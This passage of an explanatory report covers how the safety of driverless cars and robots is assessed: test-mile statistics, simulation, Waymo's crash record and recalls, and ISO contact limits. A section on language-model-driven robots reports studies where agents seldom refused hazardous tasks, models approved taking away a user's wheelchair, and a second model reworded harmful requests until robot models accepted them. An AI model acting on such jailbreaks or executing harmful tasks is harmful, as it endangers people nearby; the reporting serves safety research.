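The same figures apply to the same car in a new city. Miles already driven count in full only if the engineers are certain that the change did no harm. A doubt of 1 per cent adds 19 million miles to the testing needed, and at 80 per cent the new version needs more miles than the first version did. The engineers had strong grounds for thinking the first version was 100 times safer than people, but they have only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse than the old.

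Beyond a certain point, more safe miles driven by the old version reduce confidence in the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) explain why in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*. The engineers' statement allows all of their 20 per cent doubt to fall on the case where the old version is extremely safe and the new one is not. A very long safe record makes that case look more likely, because an extremely safe old version would produce such a record.

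They therefore ask for a stronger statement, that the new version is no worse than the old one, however safe the old one turns out to be. Adding an independent monitor that can stop the machine is one change that could support this statement. If the monitor can only prevent accidents, any situation that causes an accident with the new version would also have caused one with the old version. Safe miles driven by the old version then always increase confidence in the new one, up to a limit. If the engineers are 99 per cent sure that the change was an improvement, the old record alone can never justify more than 99 per cent confidence in the new version.

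A car fits this example imperfectly, because a monitor that brakes for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. A retrained neural network fits it even less well, because retraining may stop the network missing cyclists but make it miss pushchairs, so the engineers cannot argue that its new errors are a subset of its old ones. They have a better argument if most accidents are prevented by a simple safety subsystem that the updates don't change, because the car's overall accident rate may then change little between versions.

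A car's crash rate in a new city also depends on the mix of driving conditions there. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) allows the failure rate per mile to differ between conditions. Suppose a car crashes once in a million miles on quiet streets and ten times in a million on busy ones. It averages 1.9 crashes per million miles in a city where a tenth of its miles are busy, and 5.5 in one where half are. A company that knows both rates can calculate the second average without driving there, but it can't account for snow or trams this way if the first city had neither.

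### Testing the dangerous moments

Most miles are uneventful, and testers can skip them by staging the difficult moments. In scenario testing, they might start with a description such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". They give each quantity a range, such as 1 to 3 metres per second for the pedestrian's walking speed, and choose exact values for each test. They can run the test in a simulator or on a closed track with a dummy as the pedestrian.

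Passing 990 of 1,000 scenarios doesn't establish a car's crash rate, because the list doesn't reflect how often each situation arises on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that developers may tune the car to the required scenarios, so a pass is weak evidence about similar situations not on the list.

Language models can now write test scenarios. Some tools turn crash reports into simulated scenes, and others start from a written description of an operational design domain. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, researchers at the University of York had one language model, running on a laptop, lay out obstacles for a simulated robot while a second model criticised the layouts. They compared 512 of these layouts with 512 from each of two random generators, and ran every layout 50 times.

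The language models' layouts caused more collisions and failed runs than the random ones. In the worst-scoring layout, a dense cluster of obstacles near the start led to 89 collisions over 50 runs, and the robot ran out of time in 15 runs. But the models favoured a few patterns, such as circles and blocking lines, and usually used as many obstacles as the rules allowed. The random layouts covered the room more evenly, so the researchers recommend using both kinds. All the obstacles stood still, which makes the results weak evidence about a room with people in it.

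### Simulated traffic

Testers who want a crash rate have to keep track of how often each danger really arises. Suppose a driver cuts in sharply once in 10,000 miles, and one cut-in in 50 leads to a crash. The true rate is one crash in 500,000 miles, so 20 crashes would take 10 million miles of ordinary driving. A simulator can instead make drivers cut in every ten miles and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. It then produces 20 crashes in 10,000 miles, and the estimated rate is

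20 × 0.001 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000002 crashes per mile,

or one in 500,000 miles, the same as before. Statisticians call this technique importance sampling.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulator that makes dangerous events more frequent. The simulator's ordinary traffic comes from a model of recorded human driving, in which simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians respond to one another and to the car under test. The simulator then adds hazards, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver less than 20 metres behind a much slower vehicle may fail to brake. The designers set the overall frequency of accidents from real crash statistics, and a learned controller raises the chance of a hazard when it is most likely to matter. Sun and colleagues report that this speeds up the estimation of crash rates by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

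In one test run of Autoware, an open-source driving system, a driver cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a stop. It then moved off so slowly that the car behind ran into it. The crash required both the cut-in and the inattentive driver behind, so a test with only one hazard would have missed it.

Sun and colleagues also ran about 6,000 trials of Autoware's planning software, giving it the exact position of everything around it. It crashed about once in 240 miles, compared with once in 540,000 miles for an average human driver. Perfect perception should have made the task easier, so either the planner is very poor or the simulated traffic is harsher than real traffic. They take the result as validation of the simulator but do not compare it with Autoware's crashes on real roads, which would help show which explanation is right.

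TeraSim controls the traffic and relies on another program to simulate what the car's sensors would record. Generated-world simulators produce both at once, as video. GAIA-1, from the driverless-car company Wayve, generates driving scenes from earlier video, written instructions and the car's own actions. Sun and colleagues judged in 2025 that such systems look realistic, but that their road users often behave implausibly and their vehicles break the laws of physics, more so the longer a scene lasts. Newer systems may well stay realistic for longer. Realistic video is still not enough to estimate a crash rate, because pedestrians in the generated world must also step into the road as often as real ones do.

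### When to believe a simulated crash rate

A company can simulate billions of miles at little cost. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap simulation eases the shortage of test time but makes other doubts more important, such as whether engineers can trust the simulator and the program that marks each result as right or wrong.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. Suppose a company shows that its simulator very accurately predicts the accident rate of one version of its software. The next version very occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old version never did this, so the company had no reason to model how people would react, and the simulator shows no crash. The simulator's accuracy for the old version therefore doesn't show that it is accurate for the new one.

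Before accepting a simulated rate, an assessor therefore needs evidence that the simulation matches reality in several respects. Hazards must arise as often as they do on the streets where the car will drive. Simulated people must respond to this particar car, including its mistakes, as real people would. Simulated camera images must cause the same errors as real ones, unless the claim concerns only planning, as the one about Autoware does.

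Checking a simulator's advance predictions against results on the road is a good test of all this together. If the simulator predicts one minor collision per 100,000 miles for a new version, 5 million miles of driving should produce about 50, give or take 14. A count of 90 would discredit the simulator, while a count of 52 would support its predictions about minor collisions. Its predictions about deaths would remain almost untested, because even at the rate for human drivers, the chance of a death in 5 million miles is only about 1 in 20.

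Simulation is better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. If a simulated crash happens again on a test track with a dummy, the engineers have found a real flaw, whatever else the simulator gets wrong. Good simulation results can still raise prior confidence. In the formula of Zhao and colleagues, raising that confidence from 80 to 90 per cent cuts the required road testing from 144 million miles to 69 million. But if the simulator has left out a hazard, the company may never meet it in road testing either, because it drives 75 million fewer miles.

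## What have driverless cars on public roads shown so far?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. That is far enough to measure, without a simulator, how often they injure people. Waymo publishes data on its crashes and compares their number with how many average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

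| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Airbag goes off in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 13 | 288 | −95% |

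The counts here are approximate and follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. They include crashes that other people caused.

Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. A fleet that averaged nearly nine over this distance could have had only three by chance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. The figure for all injuries is much more precise because it is based on far more crashes.

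The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 88 that caused injuries, compared with an expected 169, and these 88 made up almost half of Waymo's total.

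### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's crash counts come from reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, which has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. For human drivers, Waymo uses police reports and official estimates of how far people drive in each county. It leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles.

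It also counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of them, but would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles.

Waymo then adjusts for where its taxis drive. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, the city averages three. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with

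0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles.

The last adjustment is for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68. Without this step, the benchmark for injuries would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

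The benchmark doesn't account for time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving at those hours than other cars do, the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should.

### Checks by other methods

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They sorted the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction at intersections. Reviewers outside the company examined the method, which Waymo still uses.

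Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a study that used liability claims instead of police reports. In a liability claim, someone seeks payment from a vehicle's insurer for an injury or damaged property. The researchers compared claims against Waymo's cars with those against human-driven cars, adjusted by postal code. Jang (2026) gives the results in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, an analysis of how to price insurance for driverless cars. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, which was 88 and 92 per cent below the rates for human-driven cars. Compared with recent models that have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference. The injury reductions,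 however, are again based on very few claims.

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They excluded about a quarter, such as those on private property, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the others to the police. Only 22 per cent met this standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower.

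The IIHS results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had, but with so few crashes the true rate could be well below or well above the human rate.

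The two methods produce very different human benchmarks. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27 for the wider urban area. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's corrections for dense streets and unreported crashes. But Teoh and colleagues also count fewer injury crashes for Waymo than the company does, because they leave out minor ones that people would probably not have reported.

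The figures least favourable to Waymo are its own count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS human rate of 1.49 across all four cities. Comparing them is unfair to Waymo, since its count includes minor injuries that people often fail to report, and the two figures cover different years. Even so, Waymo's rate is 55 per cent lower. The size of the advantage depends on the method, but the method is very unlikely to account for all of it.

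### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employees helped write most of these studies, and the company has an interest in the results. Waymo replies that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The IIHS result supports this, but IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies' own descriptions for much of the detail about each crash.

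Others object that human drivers set too low a standard, as in the Streetsblog USA headline *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The human average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not by itself make a deployment safe. Waymo answers that the comparison shows what happens when its cars replace today's driving. It would like to compare them with sober drivers too, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Before a release, it tests the cars against its model of an attentive driver.

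Professional drivers would be another natural comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but had only about a million driverless Waymo miles to compare with theirs. Waymo says public data on such drivers still doesn't cover enough kinds of crash.

Waymo's cars also often drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more severe crashes of driverless vehicles from several companies. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of them, against 66 per cent of comparable crashes with human drivers. The figure rose to 44 per cent when the driverless vehicle had passengers, so empty cars explain about two-fifths of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside,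 and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as injuries have.

Empty miles matter in another way, because a taxi may drive further than the car it replaces. Suppose it covers four empty miles for every five with a passenger. A million five-mile trips would then cause

9 × 0.67 ≈ 6 injury crashes,

compared with 5 × 3.77 ≈ 19 if the passengers had driven themselves. That is 68 per cent fewer, not 82. Waymo would cause as many injury crashes as it prevented only if its cars drove more than five miles for each mile of human driving they replaced.

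The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a separate analysis. Its record on city streets is therefore not evidence of how safely its cars drive on freeways, where some of its most serious recent problems arose.

### Has Waymo saved lives?

At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, average driving over 271.3 million miles would kill about three people:

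271.3 × 1.09 ÷ 100 ≈ 3.0.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far, but people have died in crashes involving them.

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths up to the end of 2024. At least two deaths followed in 2025. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider and drove off.

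Neither of these crashes seems to have been Waymo's fault, but a fair comparison can leave them out only if the benchmark also leaves out every human driver whose car was hit from behind in the same way.

IIHS's figures allow a better comparison, since they count every vehicle in a fatal crash and cover surface streets in Waymo's cities. Human drivers there had 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. For Waymo's mileage, that comes to

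4,895 ÷ 222,000 × 271.3 ≈ 6 vehicles.

If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the average human driver, they would have a 6 per cent chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes. Waymo's data includes only three crashes with a serious injury or death, not counting any for which Waymo could not obtain police reports. If all three were fatal, the chance of three or fewer would be 15 per cent. The evidence therefore suggests that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, but it is not yet strong enough to establish this.

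Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to test this. It cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator. The large fall in serious injuries is better evidence, provided that Waymo's rare crashes are no more violent than human ones.

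### What other companies disclose

These results may not hold for other driverless cars. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

Jang's study of crash types avoids the need for mileage by measuring what share of a company's crashes are of each type. Jang had a language model sort the crash reports and compared the results with a national sample of police reports. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. Driverless cars were rear-ended about eight times as often as they rear-ended someone else, whereas human drivers as a group are on each side equally often.

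These figures are shares of crashes rather than crash rates, so a company could lower its share of turning crashes by having more crashes of other kinds. Although the study covers every operator, 79 per cent of its driverless crashes were Waymo's, and most of the rest came from Cruise, which has since closed.

Jang also found two sources of bias in the federal data. Companies often tow a driverless car that is only slightly damaged, so counting tows makes its crashes look more severe. The companies' descriptions can bias the results in the driverless car's favour. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model, using the companies' descriptions, classified it as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang therefore used the contact data for the finding about rear-end collisions.

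Teoh and colleagues counted ten crashes up to 2024 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that people would probably have reported to the police, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the mileage. Baidu, which runs China's Apollo Go taxis, said in late 2025 that they had driven 140 million kilometres with nobody inside to take over, but NHTSA's reporting order doesn't apply in China, so there is no matching public list of crashes. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and kept the descriptions in its early crash reports confidential.

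Other companies have driven much less than Waymo in California. A paper for the California State Assembly describes Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit there. All the state's permit holders together drove 4.2 million driverless test miles in the year to November 2025, about as far as Waymo's fleet now drives in a week.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past the bus. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's recorded six.

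Waymo finished installing a software update in mid-November 2025 and filed a recall covering more than 3,000 cars in December. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and the cars usually stay in service. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update worked, because most of the school bus incidents had happened after the update was installed.

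Waymo's fleet has grown and more people are now watching for violations, so a larger count doesn't prove that the cars got worse. Human drivers also pass stopped buses. But Waymo had said the update would keep its cars stationary, and the update did not do so reliably. NHTSA has yet to establish why. One possible cause is outside the driving software, since in at least one case a remote assistant gave the car wrong information.

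### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. In April and May 2026 its cars entered closed construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, as Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Some drove past signs saying the ramp was closed. Waymo stopped using freeways in May, filed a recall in June and resumed freeway driving later in the year.

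Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280, Highway Patrol officers were holding traffic back when a Waymo tried to overtake them, partly on the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

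On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The department says Waymo must demonstrate "effective corrective actions" before it will lift the order (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, though it still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

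Later that month, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand.

### Correcting a fault or avoiding it

Waymo's remedies either try to change how the car behaves or keep it away from places where it behaves badly.

| Recall | Remedy | Intended effect |
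|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Software update | Correct the behaviour, though violations continued |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Limits on where the cars can go | Avoid the hazard |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | No freeways until a software update | Avoid the hazard, then correct the behaviour, though incidents resumed |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | No freeways while Waymo works on a solution | Avoid the hazard |
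| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | Software update | Correct the behaviour, with little evidence yet |

Keeping cars off freeways works immediately and is easy to check because freeways are on the map, but it does not show whether the cars can recognise a closed lane. Flooding is harder to avoid, since water can cover a street that was dry an hour earlier. Waymo has also suspended its whole service in Atlanta because of floods.

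School buses are even harder to avoid because they stop on ordinary streets all over a city. In late 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo declined, which left it dependent on the software update.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Unlike in the other cases, it isn't clear that the car did anything wrong. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. According to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But the comparison starts when the child appears, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly beside a school. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.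 The crash led to no recall of its own, so there is no remedy to assess.

### How few crashes and repeated failures fit together

Judging by its weekly mileage, Waymo's fleet drove about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. At its usual rate on city streets, it would have about 15 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 87 for human drivers. The 11 incidents in closed lanes injured nobody, so they did not add to the count. If one had injured a worker, the total would have risen from 15 to 16, and Waymo would still have looked far safer than human drivers. Its published comparison also leaves out freeways.

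Someone repairing the road needs to know how often a car that comes to a closed lane drives into it. Eleven incursions would be a failure rate of 1 per cent if Waymo's cars met 1,100 closed lanes in those weeks, and 25 per cent if they met 44. Either rate is compatible with the same low crash rate per mile, because closed lanes are a tiny part of all driving.

In a safety case, the crash record supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people overall than average drivers would on the same city streets. The school-bus and freeway incidents undermine the claim that Waymo can find out why its cars do something dangerous, fix the cause and check the fix before relying on it. That ability matters for future safety because Waymo keeps changing its software. The 271.3 million miles in the crash record combine many software versions, and Waymo says that separating them would leave too few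 miles to compare each one.

Waymo also keeps moving into new places. It operates in 15 metropolitan areas, but 89 per cent of the recorded miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. In the insurance analysis, Jang used about 116 million miles from four cities to calculate that an insurer estimating a city's risk should give between 12 and 46 per cent of the weight to that city's own crash record and the rest to the average across cities. For a city with no record, the estimate would have to rely entirely on evidence from elsewhere.

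More ordinary driving will gradually show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, but it is a slow way to test how they respond to closed lanes. The formula for test miles also applies to encounters with closed lanes. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without its cars entering the lane to show with 95 per cent confidence that they enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000. It could collect some encounters with a trained driver ready to brake and stage others on a closed track, as long as the cones, signs and lighting varied as much as they do on real freeways.

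## What changes when robots share rooms with people or touch them?

A driverless car is never supposed to touch anyone. Robots that pass parts to factory workers, help patients out of bed or hold surgical instruments have to work within arm's reach of people, and some have to touch them.

For decades, factories avoided the problem by keeping people and robots apart. An industrial arm typically stands inside a fence. Opening the gate trips an interlock that stops the arm, and workers outside can stop it with an emergency button. The interlock works the same way no matter who opens the gate or why, which makes it easy to assure. But the fence takes up floor space and prevents people from working beside the robot.

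### Keeping a distance

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 supplement on robots that share space with workers, describe four methods for operating a robot without a fence. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 absorbed the supplement's requirements, as The Robot Report notes. The robot can stand still whenever someone is in its area, or move only when a worker guides it by hand. The other two methods let it keep working with people nearby.

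In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone could reach it while it is still moving. The minimum distance is

S = h(t + T) + rt + b + c.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Speed of the person towards the robot | 1.6 m/s |
| t | Time the system takes to detect the person and start braking | 0.1 s |
| T | Time the robot then takes to stop | 0.4 s |
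| r | Speed of the robot towards the person | 1 m/s |
| b | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.2 m |
| c | Allowance for an outstretched arm and for measurement errors | 0.3 m |

In the example,

S = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 metres.

The person's own walking accounts for more than half of this. ISO/TS 15066 assumes 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, if the system doesn't measure how fast people are moving.

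| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 m |
| Robot moves at 0.25 m/s and stops in 0.1 s | 0.7 m |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 2.1 m |
| Robot takes 1.5 s to stop | 3.7 m |

A robot can therefore work fast when it is alone and slow down as someone approaches. The assumption about walking speed is reasonable for a factory, but a child may run across a kitchen. In a small kitchen, a robot that kept 2.1 metres from everyone would stand still much of the time.

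### How hard may a robot press?

Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how much it can hurt. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that, under ISO/TS 15066, unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain or cause even slight injuries. The limits depend on the body part and on whether the robot clamps or bumps it. People can tolerate more force in a bump because it is brief and the body can move away.

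| Body region | Clamping limit | Impact limit |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No impact acceptable |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No impact acceptable |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

The limit for clamping the face is 65 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object. There are separate limits on pressure, because the same force is more likely to injure someone through the tip of a screw than through a padded surface.

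Engineers convert an impact limit F into a maximum speed with a model that treats the body part as a mass on a spring:

v = F ÷ √(mk),

where k is the stiffness of the body part and m combines the two moving masses (their product divided by their sum). Suppose the moving part of a robot has an effective mass of 15 kilograms. For a chest, the model uses 40 kilograms and 25,000 newtons per metre, which gives a combined mass of 10.9 kilograms and a speed of

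280 ÷ √(10.9 × 25,000) ≈ 0.54 m/s.

A hand is stiffer, but it weighs only about 0.6 kilograms and the impact knocks it aside, so the same robot could hit a free hand at 1.35 m/s. A hand resting on a table can't move aside, so the clamping limit applies.

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz for DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. A machine pressed on 29 places on the body with steadily increasing force, and volunteers pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). The standard sets its limits from the spread of results.

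The force limits had a weaker basis. According to Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, they came from a survey of earlier literature, and nobody had verified them on people. The institute has since tested more than 100 people with a swinging pendulum and a clamping device to produce better values. Design World reports that the testers stopped at the first sign of swelling or bruising, or when a volunteer reached their pain threshold.

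The 100 volunteers in Mainz were healthy and aged 18 to 66 (DGUV). They are a fair sample of a factory's workforce, but their results are weak evidence about a toddler or a frail 85-year-old. A pain threshold also offers little protection to someone whose diabetes has numbed their feet. ISO 10218-2 does not cover places open to the public or to non-working adults (ISO, 2025), so a company that applies the same limits in a living room needs a separate justification for them.

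### What a force limit cannot detect

At a 2016 safety conference, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a force-limited robot is acceptable if it handles a knife, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. A push that is harmless from a padded gripper can be fatal from a blade, so engineers have to assess the robot together with whatever it holds.

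A robot can harm people without touching them. It could hand a patient the wrong tablets, or pour boiling water into a cup that a child is reaching for, while keeping every distance and force within its limits. To avoid such harm, the robot has to identify the tablets and the patient, or recognise that the water is hot and the child is about to move.

Suppose a care robot gives out six doses a day and picks the right packet 99.9 per cent of the time. It will hand over a wrong one about every

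1,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 167 days.

A separate barcode reader that blocks 99 per cent of wrong packets would extend this to about 46 years, if its failures are independent of the robot's. This works because a pharmacy can print the information needed for the check on each packet in advance. A robot has no such label to check when it must predict whether a child is about to reach for a cup.

### Robots run by language models

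Many developers now use language models to decide what a robot should do, partly because the models' training text contains a lot of information about kettles, children and medicines. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 found that this knowledge did not reliably produce safe behaviour.

In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), Yin, Pang and colleagues tested language-model agents on 750 harmless and hazardous tasks in simulated homes. The most cautious agent refused only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues asked models whether a robot should carry out various instructions. The models overwhelmingly approved taking a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user, which a robot could do without exceeding any force limit.

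Written rules help to some extent. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models generate rules for robot behaviour and then judge whether particular actions were desirable. With the best rules, the models' judgements matched people's 84.3 per cent of the time on the team's ASIMOV benchmark (2025). But people can also deliberately try to get around a model's safeguards. In 2024 Robey and colleagues used a second language model to reword harmful requests until a robot's model accepted them. They tested this method on a driving model, a wheeled robot and a commercial robot dog, and it often succeeded on every request.

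Small changes can also stop a robot doing its job. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei and colleagues tested vision-language-action models that succeeded at about 95 per cent of standard tasks with a simulated arm. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position cut success to below 30 per cent. Rewording the instructions made much less difference, and further tests indicated that this was because the models largely ignored them. A robot that has learned to pick up whatever is usually on the table may pick up a knife even when its owner has told it not to.

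Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about a robot on sale in late 2026. Most of the tests were also run in simulators or in text, and *LIBERO-Plus* counted failed tasks, not injuries. The results are better evidence about testing. A high score with the camera in one position is a poor guide to the score after someone has knocked the robot and moved the camera, and agents that could carry out household tasks well still seldom refused dangerous ones.

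### When stopping makes a robot fall

A monitor that detects danger in time can trigger an emergency stop. In a caged arm, this cuts power to the motors and engages the brakes, so the arm stays where it is. A humanoid that loses power in mid-step falls over, but the machinery standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

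Suppose a 60-kilogram humanoid has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. Falling flat releases about

60 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules.

In the spring model above, an impact at the limit for the chest transfers only 1.6 joules. Most of the energy of a fall would go into the floor, but 0.3 per cent of it would exceed the limit if it reached a person's chest.

The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the motors keep their power and the robot balances until it is standing still, so its balancing software becomes part of the emergency stop. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a small work cell to find out how much of such a stop engineers could certify by existing methods. In the cell, a Unitree G1 humanoid moved a one-inch cube between two stations. If anyone crossed a curtain of light beams on the open side, a safety-rated computer sent the robot a stop signal by radio.

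Engineers can already rate the parts that detect a person and signal a stop. In a comparable Siemens design, these parts together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. That design then cuts the power with a pair of switches, which engineers can also rate. But they have no failure rate for the last step of the humanoid's stop, because it depends on balancing software running on a computer that is not safety-rated. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the complete stop meets a safety level.

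*Built for the Real World* describes an early version of Digit, Agility Robotics' two-legged warehouse robot. Its safety controller was separate from the robot, and Digit fell over if the two lost contact. The company moved the safety computer on board and added a stop that brings the robot to rest before cutting the power. This was not enough to protect the people nearby, so the company still kept every Digit behind barriers.

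A controlled stop can also fail if it starts at the wrong moment, for example when the robot is leaning out with a heavy box. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current position. They recorded a real robot at work, recreated moments from its work in a simulator and triggered a stop at each one. Most of the stops succeeded, so they concentrated further trials on the borderline positions, where the network had most to learn. The trained network serves as a monitor that stops the robot before it reaches a position from which it probably couldn't stop safely.

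This is the Simplex architecture's switching rule with a learned estimate instead of a calculated limit. The network gives a probability rather than a guarantee, and Sun, Pan and colleagues restricted it to a known task in a known place. It also has no control over when a person presses the button.

### Digit without its barriers

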